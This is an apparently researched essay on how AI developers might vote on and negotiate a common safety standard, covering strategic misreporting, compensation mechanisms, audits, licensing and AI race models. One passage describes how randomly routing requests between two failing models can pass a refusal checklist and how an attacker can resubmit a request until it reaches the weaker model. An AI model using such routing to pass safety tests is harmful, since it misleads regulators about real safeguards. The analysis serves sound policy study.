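Who loses from a minimum quality standard depends on how the companies compete. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) explains in its survey of earlier research that a standard can help the low-quality company when companies compete on price, because it commits that company to a higher quality than it could credibly promise by itself. If companies instead choose how much to produce, any binding standard lowers both companies' profits. In the paper's own model of quantity competition, the high-quality company improves its product by at most about 0.05 units for each unit the standard forces its rival to improve.

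Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, find that a standard of intermediate strictness can help the high-cost company and reduce the low-cost company's profit. This is the opposite of the relative-cost model's prediction that the low-cost developer wants a stricter standard.

Whether competition leads AI developers to propose stricter or looser standards probably depends on what the standard covers. Business customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a developer known for reliability could lose its advantage if a standard brought everyone up to its level. Customers have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Tests for catastrophic risk are therefore closer to a pure cost, and the developer that can run them most cheaply has a reason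 to want more of them required, since they would cost its competitors more.

### When a strict standard drives a rival out

Suppose three developers, X, Y and Z, must agree on a common safety standard at level 0, 5 or 10, where 0 means no standard. X earns 10 at level 0, and each point above that costs it 1. At level 10, Y can't afford to comply and leaves the market, and X gains customers worth 8. X therefore earns 5 at level 5 and 8 at level 10, so it prefers level 0, then 10, then 5.

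Suppose Y proposes 5 and Z proposes 10. If X honestly proposes 0, the median is 5, which is X's worst outcome. If X falsely proposes 10, the median is 10, which X prefers. The median rule is therefore no longer strategy-proof, even though only one of the three developers has unusual preferences.

The same preferences produce a cycle in majority votes, like the earlier one among low, medium and high levels. Y likes 5 best and ranks 0 above 10 because it would rather have no standard than go out of business. Z likes 10 best, then 5, then 0.

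| Vote | X prefers | Y prefers | Z prefers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 against 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 against 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

No level therefore has stable majority support. If the developers voted on two levels and then put the winner against the third, the third would win, so whoever set the order of the votes would choose the standard.

Under the median rule, X's false proposal produces a level of 10, even though X and Y both prefer 0 to 10. They could get 0 if both proposed it. But if X proposed 0, Y would do better by proposing 5, which would give Y its favourite level and X its worst. X can't rely on Y to propose 0, so proposing 10 is safer.

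Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, shows how such preferences can arise from ordinary competition. In one version of the model, two companies compete on quality and price, and one pays 50% more than the other for the same quality. Without a standard, the lower-cost company sells the lower-quality product and makes a small profit. Lutz's formulas imply that a standard 40% above the quality it would choose cuts its profit by about a sixth, and a standard at double that quality eliminates the profit if its rival stays. But it can then move to a higher quality at which its rival can't make money. The rival leaves, and the lower-cost company earns about 23 times as much as it did without a standard.

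The lower-cost producer in this model likes a strict standard best, no standard second and a middling one least, so it may have a reason to propose a lower standard than it wants. If one of two other voters proposed no standard and the other a middling one, its honest proposal would produce the middling standard. If it falsely proposed no standard, that would be the outcome, which it prefers. A mediator who knew that a developer had such preferences couldn't tell in which direction it would misstate them without knowing what it expected the others to propose.

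Lutz warns that the results are sensitive to the exact standard and the difference in costs. If the other company had the cost advantage, the same standard would drive out the first company instead. A developer that proposes a strict standard to drive out a rival therefore needs to know that rival's costs fairly well, or it may drive itself out. Tsoy also finds that very strict rules could make a model provider leave the market, but that analysis has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risk. Neither Lutz nor Tsoy estimates how strict a standard would have to be to make any real AI developer leave.

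The damage these preferences do depends on the voting rule. Barberà and colleagues characterise how far preferences can depart from single-peakedness before a median-type rule stops being strategy-proof. The limit depends on how much power the rule gives each voter. Under the minimum rule, for example, X can always get its favourite level, 0, by proposing it. Its preference for 10 over 5 therefore never affects its proposal, so X proposes honestly, but the resulting standard is 0.

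The parties could instead keep the median rule but limit the scale to levels that would not force any developer out. In the example, X would then choose between 0 and 5 and have no reason to lie. But someone would have to know how strict a standard Y could survive, and Y would have a reason to understate it. This ceiling would also limit everyone's safety work to what the weakest developer could survive.

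### When each developer holds part of the evidence

The examples so far assume that each developer knows its own peak. But a developer's best level also depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, and its rivals may have found evidence about that in their own tests. Economists call this situation interdependent values, as opposed to private values, where nobody else's information would change a party's mind. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) note in *Voting with interdependent values* that the median rule's strategy-proofness depends on private values.

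In an invented example, developers A, B and C each test their own models and get a private reading of the danger, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Each developer's best level for the common standard is halfway between its own reading and the average of the other two. The readings are 2 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C. If everyone could see all three, the best levels would be 4.25 for A, 4.75 for B and 6 for C, and the median rule would set the standard at 4.75.

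If the readings are secret, B has to estimate the others' readings. B's proposal sets the level only if one rival proposes less and the other proposes more. If proposals rise with readings, one rival's reading is then between 0 and 4, averaging 2, and the other's is between 4 and 10, averaging 7. Together they average 4.5, so B should propose 4.25, halfway between 4.5 and its own reading of 4. By the same reasoning, A should propose 2.75 and C should propose 8, so the level is 4.25. If B overlooked when its proposal sets the level and used 5, the average of all possible readings, it might propose 4.5 instead.

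In its calculation, B assumes that the others reason the same way. If it expected A and C to exaggerate, it would draw different conclusions from being in the middle and make a different proposal. So B's best proposal now depends on its beliefs about the others, even though the median rule was supposed to make those beliefs irrelevant.

The rule also discards information. The level is 4.25 whether C's reading is 5 or 10, because C's proposal affects the level only by being above B's. With public readings, the level would be 3.75 for a reading of 5 and 5 for a reading of 10. The most alarming test result in the industry could therefore have no more effect on the standard than a mildly worrying one.

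Averaging uses every proposal, so it might handle this situation better, but it also gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Grüner and Kiel (2004), in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, compared how well the two rules perform when each party's private information mainly affects its own best outcome but also affects everyone else's, at different degrees of interdependence. They proved that the resulting game has two equilibria in which all parties follow the same strategy.

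Rosar (2015) obtained a stronger result in *Continuous decisions by a committee*. If private information is uniformly distributed, as in the example, and the designer sets the best possible limits on what parties may propose, averaging does better than the median for any number of parties and any degree of interdependence. For large groups, this also holds for a general class of other distributions.

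Rosar's result is a serious argument against the median rule, but its conditions would be hard to meet here. The designer must choose the limits well, which probably requires a good idea of the developers' private evidence. The comparison also adds up the interests of the parties that vote and leaves out the public. It also isn't clear that tighter limits generally help. For a class of related games, Rausser and colleagues find that widening the limits makes everyone together better off when the limits are narrower than the range of the parties' information, and makes no difference once they are wider.

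Sharing the evidence before anyone proposes a level would address the cause of the problem. If A, B and C published their readings, each would know its peak, and the median rule would be strategy-proof again. But they couldn't rely on one another's reports of the readings. A's peak would be 4.25 and C's would be 6, while the median would be 4.75, so A would want the others to believe the danger is lower than it is, and C would want them to believe it is higher.

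Outside evaluators could run the same tests on every developer's models and release all the results at once. The continuing access that Amodei proposes for verifying commitments could also let them provide these results before a vote. They could publish scores without the details that would help a competitor or someone planning an attack. The scores would still omit whatever developers had learned outside the tests, so this would solve only part of the problem.

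Developers could also vote in stages, for example on whether the level should be at least 3, then at least 4, and so on. Gershkov and colleagues consider voting procedures of this kind as well as single votes. Developers could learn from one another's votes along the way. But C, whose reading is the highest, might then vote for more strictness than it wanted in order to convince B that the danger was greater.

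### Proposals as signals

The strategy-proofness theorem assumes that developers care only about the resulting level, but they may also care about what their proposals reveal. Investors may read a low proposal as a sign that a company is about to release something profitable, and rivals may read it as a sign that its safety work is slow or expensive.

A developer whose peak is above the median can exaggerate to look responsible without changing the agreed level, but the level rises if the middle developer exaggerates. In the earlier example with peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, if the developer with a peak of 4 proposed 7 to impress the public, the level would rise to 7. That developer would propose 7 only if it valued its reputation enough to accept a level three steps above its peak, or believed its proposal was unlikely to be decisive.

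Regulators are an especially important audience because they can use a proposal as evidence of what standard a company can afford to meet. Puller models a regulator that sets a standard, watches companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and then revises it. A company that expects its success to lead to a stricter rule has a reason to invest less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Car manufacturers have faced accusations of stalling for this reason. If governments used developers' proposals when writing laws, a developer that could easily afford a safety level of 8 might propose 4.

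The wish to burden rivals works in the opposite direction. In Puller's model, a company may innovate more to bring about a rule that its competitors will find expensive. A regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance may even get more clean technology than one that can. Similarly, the AI developers with the cheapest safety work could propose too little if they worry more about future rules, or too much if they care more about raising their competitors' costs.

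*Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) shows that if the high-quality company commits to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. In Ronnen's model, the leader improves its product in response to a stricter rule. A leader that has already committed to a quality level will not, which is probably why the regulator gains less from a strict standard. An AI developer that publicly limits itself before a law is made may therefore weaken that law, though it may not intend this.

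Sealed proposals would reduce some of these problems. A trusted third party could collect them, announce only the median and destroy the rest, so investors and regulators would see no individual proposals. But in a small group, developers could infer a lot from the median. If one of three developers proposed 2 and the median was 5, it would know that one rival had proposed exactly 5 and the other at least 5. Regulators would also learn something from the median. If the developers voted every year, they might lower their proposals to avoid a stricter rule later.

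Secrecy also fails if developers can prove what they proposed. A developer that had proposed 10 would want to say so, and people would draw conclusions about any company that stayed silent. The procedure would therefore have to leave developers with no proof of their proposals, just as voters leave a polling booth with no proof of how they voted. Anyone could still claim to have proposed 10, but others would have little reason to believe it. Lack of proof would also make it harder for one developer to buy another's vote, though in a small group the buyer might be able to infer from the chosen level whether the other had voted as promised.

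Sealing the proposals would not stop a developer from favouring a level because it hurts a rival, and it would hide any evidence of danger in the proposals. The developers could avoid the second problem by having evaluators publish test results for every company before the vote. Outsiders could then compare the chosen level with the published evidence, even though they couldn't tell which developer had proposed what.

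## Misreported costs, compensation and the decision to join

Under the median rule, developers propose levels for the standard and don't report costs, so a developer gains nothing by exaggerating its testing costs. But negotiators often want to make a standard easier on parties that would struggle to meet it, for example by exempting them, giving them longer to comply or paying part of their costs. If an agreement bases these concessions on reported costs, a developer that expects one has a reason to overstate its costs.

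### An exemption for high costs

This example uses invented sums of money for the five developers with peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. Each developer gains $42 million for every one-level rise in the industry's average. Its own level *L* costs it *cL*²/2, where *c* is $42 million divided by its peak, so developers with lower peaks have higher costs. The median rule sets the level at 4, but the agreement partly exempts any developer that reports a cost of more than $100 million for reaching level 4, which then has to reach only level 2.

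| Developer's peak | True cost of level 4 | Overstatement needed for the exemption | Gain from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $336 million | none | $235 million |
| 3 | $112 million | none | $67 million |
| 4 | $84 million | over $16 million | $46 million |
| 7 | $48 million | over $52 million | $19 million |
| 10 | $34 million | over $66 million | $8 million |

Each developer's gain from lying is its saving minus $16.8 million, because halving its own level lowers the industry average by 0.4. The peak-4 developer has the strongest reason to lie, while the developer with the lowest costs has to tell the biggest lie and gains the least from it. But all five gain by lying, whatever the others claim. If nobody checks the claims, all five will end up at level 2, half the level they voted for. The developers with peaks of 4, 7 and 10 then earn $63 million, $72 million and $76 million,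 compared with $84 million, $120 million and $134 million without the exemption.

The exemption can also stop the median rule from being strategy-proof, because proposals then serve as evidence about costs. If everyone knows that a step in the average is worth $42 million to each developer, others can infer a cost of $34 million from a proposal of 10, and only proposals below about 3.4 are consistent with a cost above $100 million. The peak-4 developer could therefore propose 3.3 to make its cost claim believable. Since it is the middle developer, the level would fall to 3.3. If only the developers with peaks of 1, 3 and 4 get the exemption, the peak-4 developer earns about $85 million this way, compared with $50 million if it proposes 4 and reports its true cost.

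The type of concession affects how much a developer overstates its costs. With a cut-off, a developer has no reason to claim much more than $100 million. If a fund repays a fixed share of reported costs, every extra million claimed brings in more money, so only the fear of exposure limits the claim. Similarly, if higher costs earn a longer phase-in period, a larger claim gains the developer more time. Tiers based on revenue or training compute do not require cost claims, but a developer near the boundary may stay just below it or move work to a subsidiary.

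### Paying for changing the decision

Developers could instead report their gains and losses under rules that make honesty the best choice. The best-known example is the pivotal mechanism, which uses a payment named after the economist Edward Clarke. Each party reports what a single proposed standard is worth to it, and the parties adopt the standard if the reports add up to more than zero. A party whose report changes the decision pays the total loss that the change causes the others.

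Suppose a standard would give developer A a net gain of 6 and cost B 3 and C 1. The total is 2, so they adopt it. Without A, the total would be −4 and the standard would fail, so A pays 4. B and C pay nothing, because the standard would pass without either of them.

None of the three can gain by lying. A pays 4 whether it reports 5 or 50, and if it reported less than 4, the standard would be rejected and A would lose its net gain of 2. B could block the standard by claiming a loss of more than 5, but because its report would change the decision, it would have to pay 5 to avoid losing 3. C could block it by claiming a loss of more than 3, but would have to pay 3 to avoid losing 1.

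A's payment has to leave the group. If B received the money as compensation, it could raise the payment from 4 to 5 by claiming a loss of 4 instead of 3, and the standard would still pass. But when the money leaves, A keeps 2, B loses 3 and C loses 1, so together they are 2 worse off than with no standard. B and C would refuse to join if they could.

An outside funder could solve the last problem by paying each developer the sum of the others' reported gains and losses. A would pay 4, B would receive 5 and C would receive 3. Each would then gain 2, equal to the group's total, so all three would report honestly and want to join. But the funder would have to put in 4. Without a funder, the developers could agree in advance that A pays 3 to B and 1 to C, and that the standard takes effect only if all three sign. Nobody could gain by misreporting, and the payments would balance. But if B's loss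 were 4 instead of 3, B would refuse to sign, even though the standard would still give the group a total gain of 1.

This conflict is general and, according to *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013), well known from research on public goods. A mechanism usually cannot reach the efficient outcome while also making honesty the best choice, balancing its budget and letting every party refuse.

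### Who would join at level 4

The participation constraint requires that each party prefer joining to staying out. In the five-developer example, dividing each payoff by *c* gives *ps* − *s*²/2 for a developer with peak *p* when everyone meets level *s*. This is positive only if *s* is less than 2*p*. At level 4, the payoffs are −4, 4, 8, 20 and 32, so the developer with a peak of 1 would prefer no standard to this one. It would accept any level below 2.

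That comparison assumes that without an agreement nobody does any safety work. But each developer would choose *p*/5 by itself, as in the earlier testing-hours example, and would benefit from the others' work. Its payoff from refusing therefore depends on how the others respond. The table gives each developer's payoff if it alone refuses. In the third column, the other four vote again and take the lower of the two middle proposals.

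| Developer's peak | All five meet level 4 | It refuses and the other four continue | Its refusal ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 32 | 26.0 | 8.0 |

The developers with peaks of 1, 3 and 4 would each do better outside the agreement if the others continued it. The developers with peaks of 7 and 10 stay in, because the median would fall to 3 if either left. But if the other three left, the peak-7 developer would have to meet level 7 with only one partner, and it would be worse off than with no agreement.

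If a single refusal would end the agreement, only the peak-1 developer refuses. It would refuse any common level, because even level 1, its own peak, would give it only 0.5, compared with 1.0 without an agreement. It would need about $209 million to accept level 4, which the other four could afford because they gain about $247 million between them. However, the peak-1 developer could demand almost the full $247 million by overstating its costs, and the others could each understate their gains to pay less.

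Paying the peak-1 developer to comply would also reduce the industry's total earnings. Its costs are so high that the five developers together earn $226 million if all of them meet level 4, but $402 million if it stays out and does as it likes.

### Climate treaties with private costs

Martimort and Sand-Zantman study the same choice for climate treaties. Their model has a very large number of small countries. A country that makes an effort *e* to cut pollution keeps a share α of the benefit, and the rest goes to the whole world. The effort costs it *e*²/(2θ), where θ is its efficiency. The treaty cannot take θ into account directly, for instance because only the country knows it. Everyone can observe effort. Countries can make payments through a common fund that receives no outside money. If any country refuses the treaty, each goes back to business as usual and makes an effort of αθ, although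 θ would be best for the world.

They find that a treaty can achieve the best outcome for the world only if α is no greater than θ₀/(2*m* − θ₀), where θ₀ is the lowest efficiency and *m* is the average. If efficiency varies evenly between 1 and 2, the limit is one half. Cooperation is therefore easier when countries keep less of the benefit of their own efforts. Such countries do little by themselves, so they lose a lot if the treaty collapses. The gains from cooperating are then large enough to cover the payments that stop efficient countries from posing as inefficient ones.

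For an AI developer, α corresponds to the share of the benefit from its safety work that it keeps, for instance because customers pay for reliability. That share is probably small for work that prevents catastrophes, which makes an agreement easier, but a wide spread of costs makes it harder. In the five-developer example, each developer keeps a fifth of the benefit of its own work. The developers' peaks correspond to θ, and peaks from 1 to 10 with an average of 5 give a limit of one ninth. A fifth is above that limit, so the best outcome is unattainable if a result for very many countries is a fair guide to five companies.

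Tradable duties don't remove the limit. *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012) considers a market where every country starts with the same duty to cut pollution and can pay others to do part of it. The market gives every participant the right incentive to make an effort. But inefficient countries have to pay others to make the cuts they can't afford, and they prefer to refuse when α exceeds the limit. Lighter duties would keep them in, but only if someone knew which countries were inefficient.

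When the best outcome is out of reach, Martimort and Sand-Zantman propose a menu of two options. A country can pay a small fixed sum into the fund and carry on as before, or pay a larger sum and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort. If α is 0.85 and efficiency is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the most efficient 30% of countries choose the subsidy. They pay 0.247 and receive 0.15 per unit, which gives the most efficient country a total of 0.30. The others pay 0.012 each, which equals the benefit they expect from the subsidised countries' extra effort, so they are exactly as well off as they would be if the treaty collapsed. No country has to state its costs, because its choice roughly reveals them.

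The menu has the same effect as leaving out the peak-1 developer, except that the high-cost party contributes money. The menu suits climate policy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but it suits catastrophic AI risk much less well. If one careless developer can cause a disaster, extra testing by its rivals doesn't make up for its carelessness, and the menu would let the developers with the most expensive safety work keep doing as little as before. It might work better for shared goods such as safety research or evaluation tools, which benefit everyone whoever produces them.

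What happens after a refusal matters as much in this model as in the five-developer example. Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove that if the other countries would carry on regardless, no treaty can improve on business as usual, because a tiny country loses nothing by leaving. This is too pessimistic for a small group of AI developers. In the example, the developers with peaks of 7 and 10 stay in even though the others would continue without them, because their own votes affect the level. If instead the members could threaten to stop all their efforts whenever anyone refused, the best outcome would always be possible. Martimort and Sand-Zantman call this threat unrealistic because carrying it out would hurt the members themselves.

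They also consider countries that join and then don't pay. If payments fall due after countries have chosen their efforts, an inefficient country can benefit from the others' efforts for one period without paying, then let the treaty collapse. This lowers the limit on α. With efficiency between 1 and 2, and countries that value the next period at 90% of this one, the limit drops from 0.5 to about 0.44. Collecting the money before the work starts avoids this problem.

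### What a refusal reveals

Rivals may also change their behaviour because of what they learn from a refusal. Economists have studied this in cartels, whose members agree to restrict output so they can overcharge customers. Cartels are generally illegal, but they resemble a safety agreement in that rivals with privately known costs must all accept a restriction, and any of them can refuse.

Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, ask which cartel agreements are possible when firms can misstate their production costs and leave if the agreement doesn't pay them enough. If a defection leads back to ordinary competition, large cartels can't achieve monopoly profits, but they can if the agreement takes effect without unanimous approval. Large cartels can also collude perfectly, whatever the approval rule, if the uncertainty concerns a cost that all firms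 share. AI developers might share some costs, such as the fees of specialist evaluators, but the cost of delaying a release differs from one company to the next. There are also only a few frontier developers, so results about large cartels apply only loosely to them.

In a second paper, *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, Cramton and Palfrey (1990) give an example with two firms. Each firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that firm knows it. A neutral third party proposes that the lower-cost firm produce the monopoly quantity, while the other produces nothing and receives a share of the revenue. The shares are set so that both firms report their costs honestly. If either firm votes against the proposal, they compete by choosing quantities.

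If firms learned nothing from a refusal, both would always accept. Even the firm that benefits least, with a cost of about 0.22, expects a profit of 0.0999 from the cartel, compared with 0.093 from competition. But low-cost firms gain less from the cartel than high-cost firms, so the other firm takes a refusal as a sign of low cost. It then expects its rival to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which raises the profit of the firm that refused. Cramton and Palfrey show that the only self-consistent interpretation of a refusal is that the firm's cost lies between 0 and 0.444. Firms with those costs then prefer to refuse, so the agreement fails.

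Cramton and Palfrey also give an example in which learning from a refusal helps an agreement. Suppose a proposal sets a small minimum quantity for any firm that produces at all. High-cost firms that would have produced less than this would refuse if their rivals inferred nothing from the refusal. But rivals would infer that a firm that refuses has high costs, which would leave it worse off when they compete, so high-cost firms accept. These results depend on how firms interpret a surprising vote. Cramton and Palfrey note that the monopoly agreement survives under a well-known weaker restriction on what firms may infer.

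In the cartel example, a firm gains by appearing strong because its rival responds by producing less. AI developers may instead respond to a strong rival by speeding up, much as participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices. If so, a company that refused a safety standard, and so appeared ready to release something powerful, would face a faster race, which would give it a reason to sign. But if its rivals thought they could no longer catch up, they might slow down, and the company would then benefit from refusing.

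### How far audits can replace incentives

Audits could make some of these incentives unnecessary. In the exemption example, the peak-4 developer gains $46 million from its false claim. If auditors catch one false claim in four, a fine of more than $185 million would deter it, as well as the developers with peaks of 7 and 10, which gain less. But cost estimates are uncertain, so a fine this large can also deter honest claims. The peak-3 developer qualifies honestly with a true cost of $112 million, but an auditor who underestimated its cost by 11% would put it below the cut-off and fine it.

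Auditors can check salaries, testing contracts and computer time, but not the cost of releasing a model a month late, which depends on sales that never happened and on what rivals would have done. Martimort and Sand-Zantman make a similar distinction for climate policy, where satellites can measure emissions but there is little information about how politically difficult it is to cut them. A developer that expects to be repaid for audited spending also has less reason to test cheaply.

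A regulator can avoid asking about costs by testing the product and letting companies decide whether entering the market is worthwhile. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) analyse a system in which a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets the highest price it may charge based on its model's test results. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fee is 10 and the licence allows a price of 30 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. A provider whose model has a one-in-four chance of passing expects to earn 7.5, less than the fee, and stays out. A provider whose model has a nine-in-ten chance expects to earn 27 and enters. Providers use what they know about their own models to decide, so the regulator doesn't need to inspect the models' internals.

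Singh and colleagues prove that such a system can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if a mixture of non-compliant test results is always non-compliant too (they also need a technical condition on borderline cases). Checklists often violate the condition on mixtures. Suppose a model must refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and 80% of those about biological weapons. One model refuses 100% of the cyberattack requests and 70% of the biological weapons requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 85% of both kinds and passes, although neither model has improved. An attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the model that is weaker on that kind. If the regulator rejects every result that such mixing could produce, it also rejects some compliant providers.

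Their method could help to enforce a safety level that developers have already agreed on, if tests can measure it, but it would not determine what that level should be. The model also considers one provider at a time and assumes that its earnings don't depend on what other providers do. When only a few developers compete, a licence is worth more if a rival stays out, so a fee that deters a careless developer in a crowded market may not deter it after a competitor leaves.

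## How strict the chosen standard would be and how much it would reduce risk

Even if developers make honest proposals, the median may be far from the level that would be best for them together, and further still from the level that would be best for everyone else. Economists have studied the first of these gaps for climate policy, and several recent models of the AI race give a rough idea of how a lax or strict common standard might affect the risk of catastrophe.

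### A worldwide vote on one carbon price

In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), the economist Martin Weitzman imagined an assembly that sets one minimum price on carbon emissions by majority vote, with one vote for every person in the world. Each country collects the price from its own emitters and keeps the money, so a higher price costs the country only what it spends to emit less.

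At a price of *P*, a voter cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost *P*. Suppose a one-dollar rise makes this voter cut *s* more tonnes and makes the whole world cut *S* more tonnes. The voter pays *P* × *s* for its own extra cuts. If each tonne that anyone emits does the voter *d* of harm, the world's extra cuts save it *d* × *S*. It wants the price to go up as long as the saving exceeds the cost, so its favourite price is

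*P* = *d* × *S*/*s*.

If the price applied only to this voter, raising it would bring only the voter's own cuts, and the voter would choose *P* = *d*. When the vote sets a price for everyone, the voter prefers a price *S*/*s* times as high, because it pays for its own cuts and benefits from everyone's. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against self-interest. For the same reason, a developer in the earlier example wanted 500 hours of testing under a binding rule but did only 100 without one.

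When all voters are identical, *S*/*s* equals the number of voters, so each proposes a price equal to the harm that a tonne does to all of them together. This is the best price for the group, and economists call it the social cost of carbon. When voters differ, the best price is still the sum of everyone's harm. If they all respond equally to the price, each voter's favourite price is its own harm times the number of voters, and the vote picks the median favourite. The ratio of the chosen price to the best price then equals the ratio of median harm to mean harm, so the vote is nearly efficient when the median and mean are close.

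Weitzman sees no obvious reason why the price the assembly would choose should differ much from the social cost of carbon. He cites an estimate by Matthew Kotchen, another economist, that the assembly would choose $51 per tonne when the social cost was $40. Weitzman treats the two as practically the same, because other estimates of the social cost run from under $10 to over $100. But we can't tell from estimates this uncertain whether the vote would come close to the social cost. The derivation also assumes that harm rises in proportion to emissions and that emission cuts rise in proportion to the price.

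### The best level for five developers

The five developers with peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 would choose level 4. Whether that is too lax or too strict for them as a group depends on why their peaks differ.

Suppose safety work costs every developer the same, but they gain different amounts from it. A common level *s* gives a developer with peak *p* a net gain of *ps* − *s*²/2, measured in the same units for everyone. The five gains add up to 25*s* − 2.5*s*², which is largest at 5, the mean of the peaks. The total is 62.5 at level 5 and 60 at level 4, which the vote chooses, so the vote achieves 96% of the possible gain. With payoffs of this shape, the share lost is the square of the proportional error, so a level 20% too low loses only 4%.

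A group loses more when its members' peaks are skewed. If the strictest of the five developers had a peak of 30 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 9 but the outcome of the vote would stay at 4, and the group would lose 31% of the possible gain.

Suppose instead that the developers gain equally but pay different amounts, as in the earlier example, where each gained $42 million for every step in the industry's average. The peaks are the same, but the best common level is now about 2.7, because level 4 is so expensive for the developer whose peak is 1. The vote therefore sets too strict a standard, and the group earns $226 million instead of the $287 million it could earn at the best level. A mediator who sees only the proposals can't tell which of these situations the developers are in.

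Weitzman's assembly avoids part of this problem by voting on a price. Each emitter then cuts as much as is worthwhile at that price, so most of the cuts happen where they are cheap, whereas a common safety level is the same for every developer. Suppose the five developers voted on a sum of money, and each then had to raise its own safety level until the next step would cost more than that sum. The best sum would be $42 million, which would bring each developer to its own peak and earn the group $525 million.

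The developers would not vote for exactly that. By Weitzman's formula, the peak-1 developer would propose $210 million and the peak-10 developer only $21 million. The order is reversed because the developer with the cheapest safety work would have to do most of the extra. The median proposal would be $52.5 million, and the group would earn about $492 million, more than twice what it would earn by voting on a level. But like the menu for climate treaties, this works only if one company's safety work can make up for another's.

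### People who have no vote

Everyone alive has a vote in Weitzman's assembly, so every living person's harm from climate change is reflected in somebody's proposal. If only developers vote, their proposals reflect harm to other people only to the extent that developers care about it.

In the version with equal costs, suppose the public gains as much from each step as the five developers do together. The best level for society is then 10, twice the developers' best, but the vote still gives 4, which captures 64% of the possible gain to the public and developers combined. If the public gains nine times as much as the developers do together, the best level is 50, far above the top of the scale, and a level of 4 captures 15% of the possible gain.

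Nobody has measured the public's stake, but for catastrophic risks it is probably many times larger than the industry's. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but a catastrophe could kill people outside it. The public also loses when useful AI is delayed, so the strictest standard isn't necessarily the best for it. Phantom proposals that act as public seats could make the chosen standard stricter, but only as far as the founders of the agreement allow.

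### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As Fudenberg and Koh describe the model, developers make a single, final choice, and wanting to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. These firms have an especially strong reason to want a binding rule.

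*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. In its model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute in fixed proportions among capability research, safety research and serving customers. More capability research shortens the period.

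The monthly risk of catastrophe grows with the capability of AI systems and the speed at which they improve, and it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each stage knowing more about safety, but it also exposes them to danger for more months. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add risk, and no rule should require it.

A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a basic value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A developer that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

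Suppose that total risk (strictly, the monthly hazard added up over the whole period) would fall by *V* if all three developers arrived one month later, and by *V*/3 if only one did. A developer that delayed alone would give up about 2.75% of its expected payoff, 0.25% because it is paid later and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It would therefore accept the delay only if *V*/3 were at least 2.75%, which means *V* must be at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three arrive later together and nobody's odds change, so the delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

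In Gan's main scenario, racing developers use 50% of their compute for capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three developers, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 5.8% chance. The takeoff is only about four times as long, despite the much smaller share, because compute doubles every six months and reaches about 2,900 times its starting level by the end.

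Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes them as judgements used to illustrate a scenario. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend 50% on research. The model's own result is the size of the gap between the race and the common rule, given those inputs.

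The gap varies considerably with the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the contest is half as decisive, racing developers spend only 8% on research, and the risk without any rule is 49%. The risk without any rule is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. The model can't reproduce a race at 50% if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Racing is faster and riskier than the common rule in all of Gan's reported cases, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

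### What a vote would produce in Gan's model

Gan doesn't model a vote, but the three developers are identical, so all would propose 0.06% and the median rule would choose it. Real developers disagree about the danger. One that put the risk at 25% would want to spend 0.72% on capability research, which by Gan's formula means a takeoff of about 48 months. If two of the three put the risk at 25%, their proposal would win. If the true risk were 75%, the chance of catastrophe would then be between 12% and 33%, compared with 6% if the developers had judged the danger correctly.

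A compromise may remove much less of the risk. If the developers would accept at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule has them spend 7.7% on research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. A looser cap of 10%, a fifth of what racing developers spend, leaves the chance at 52%.

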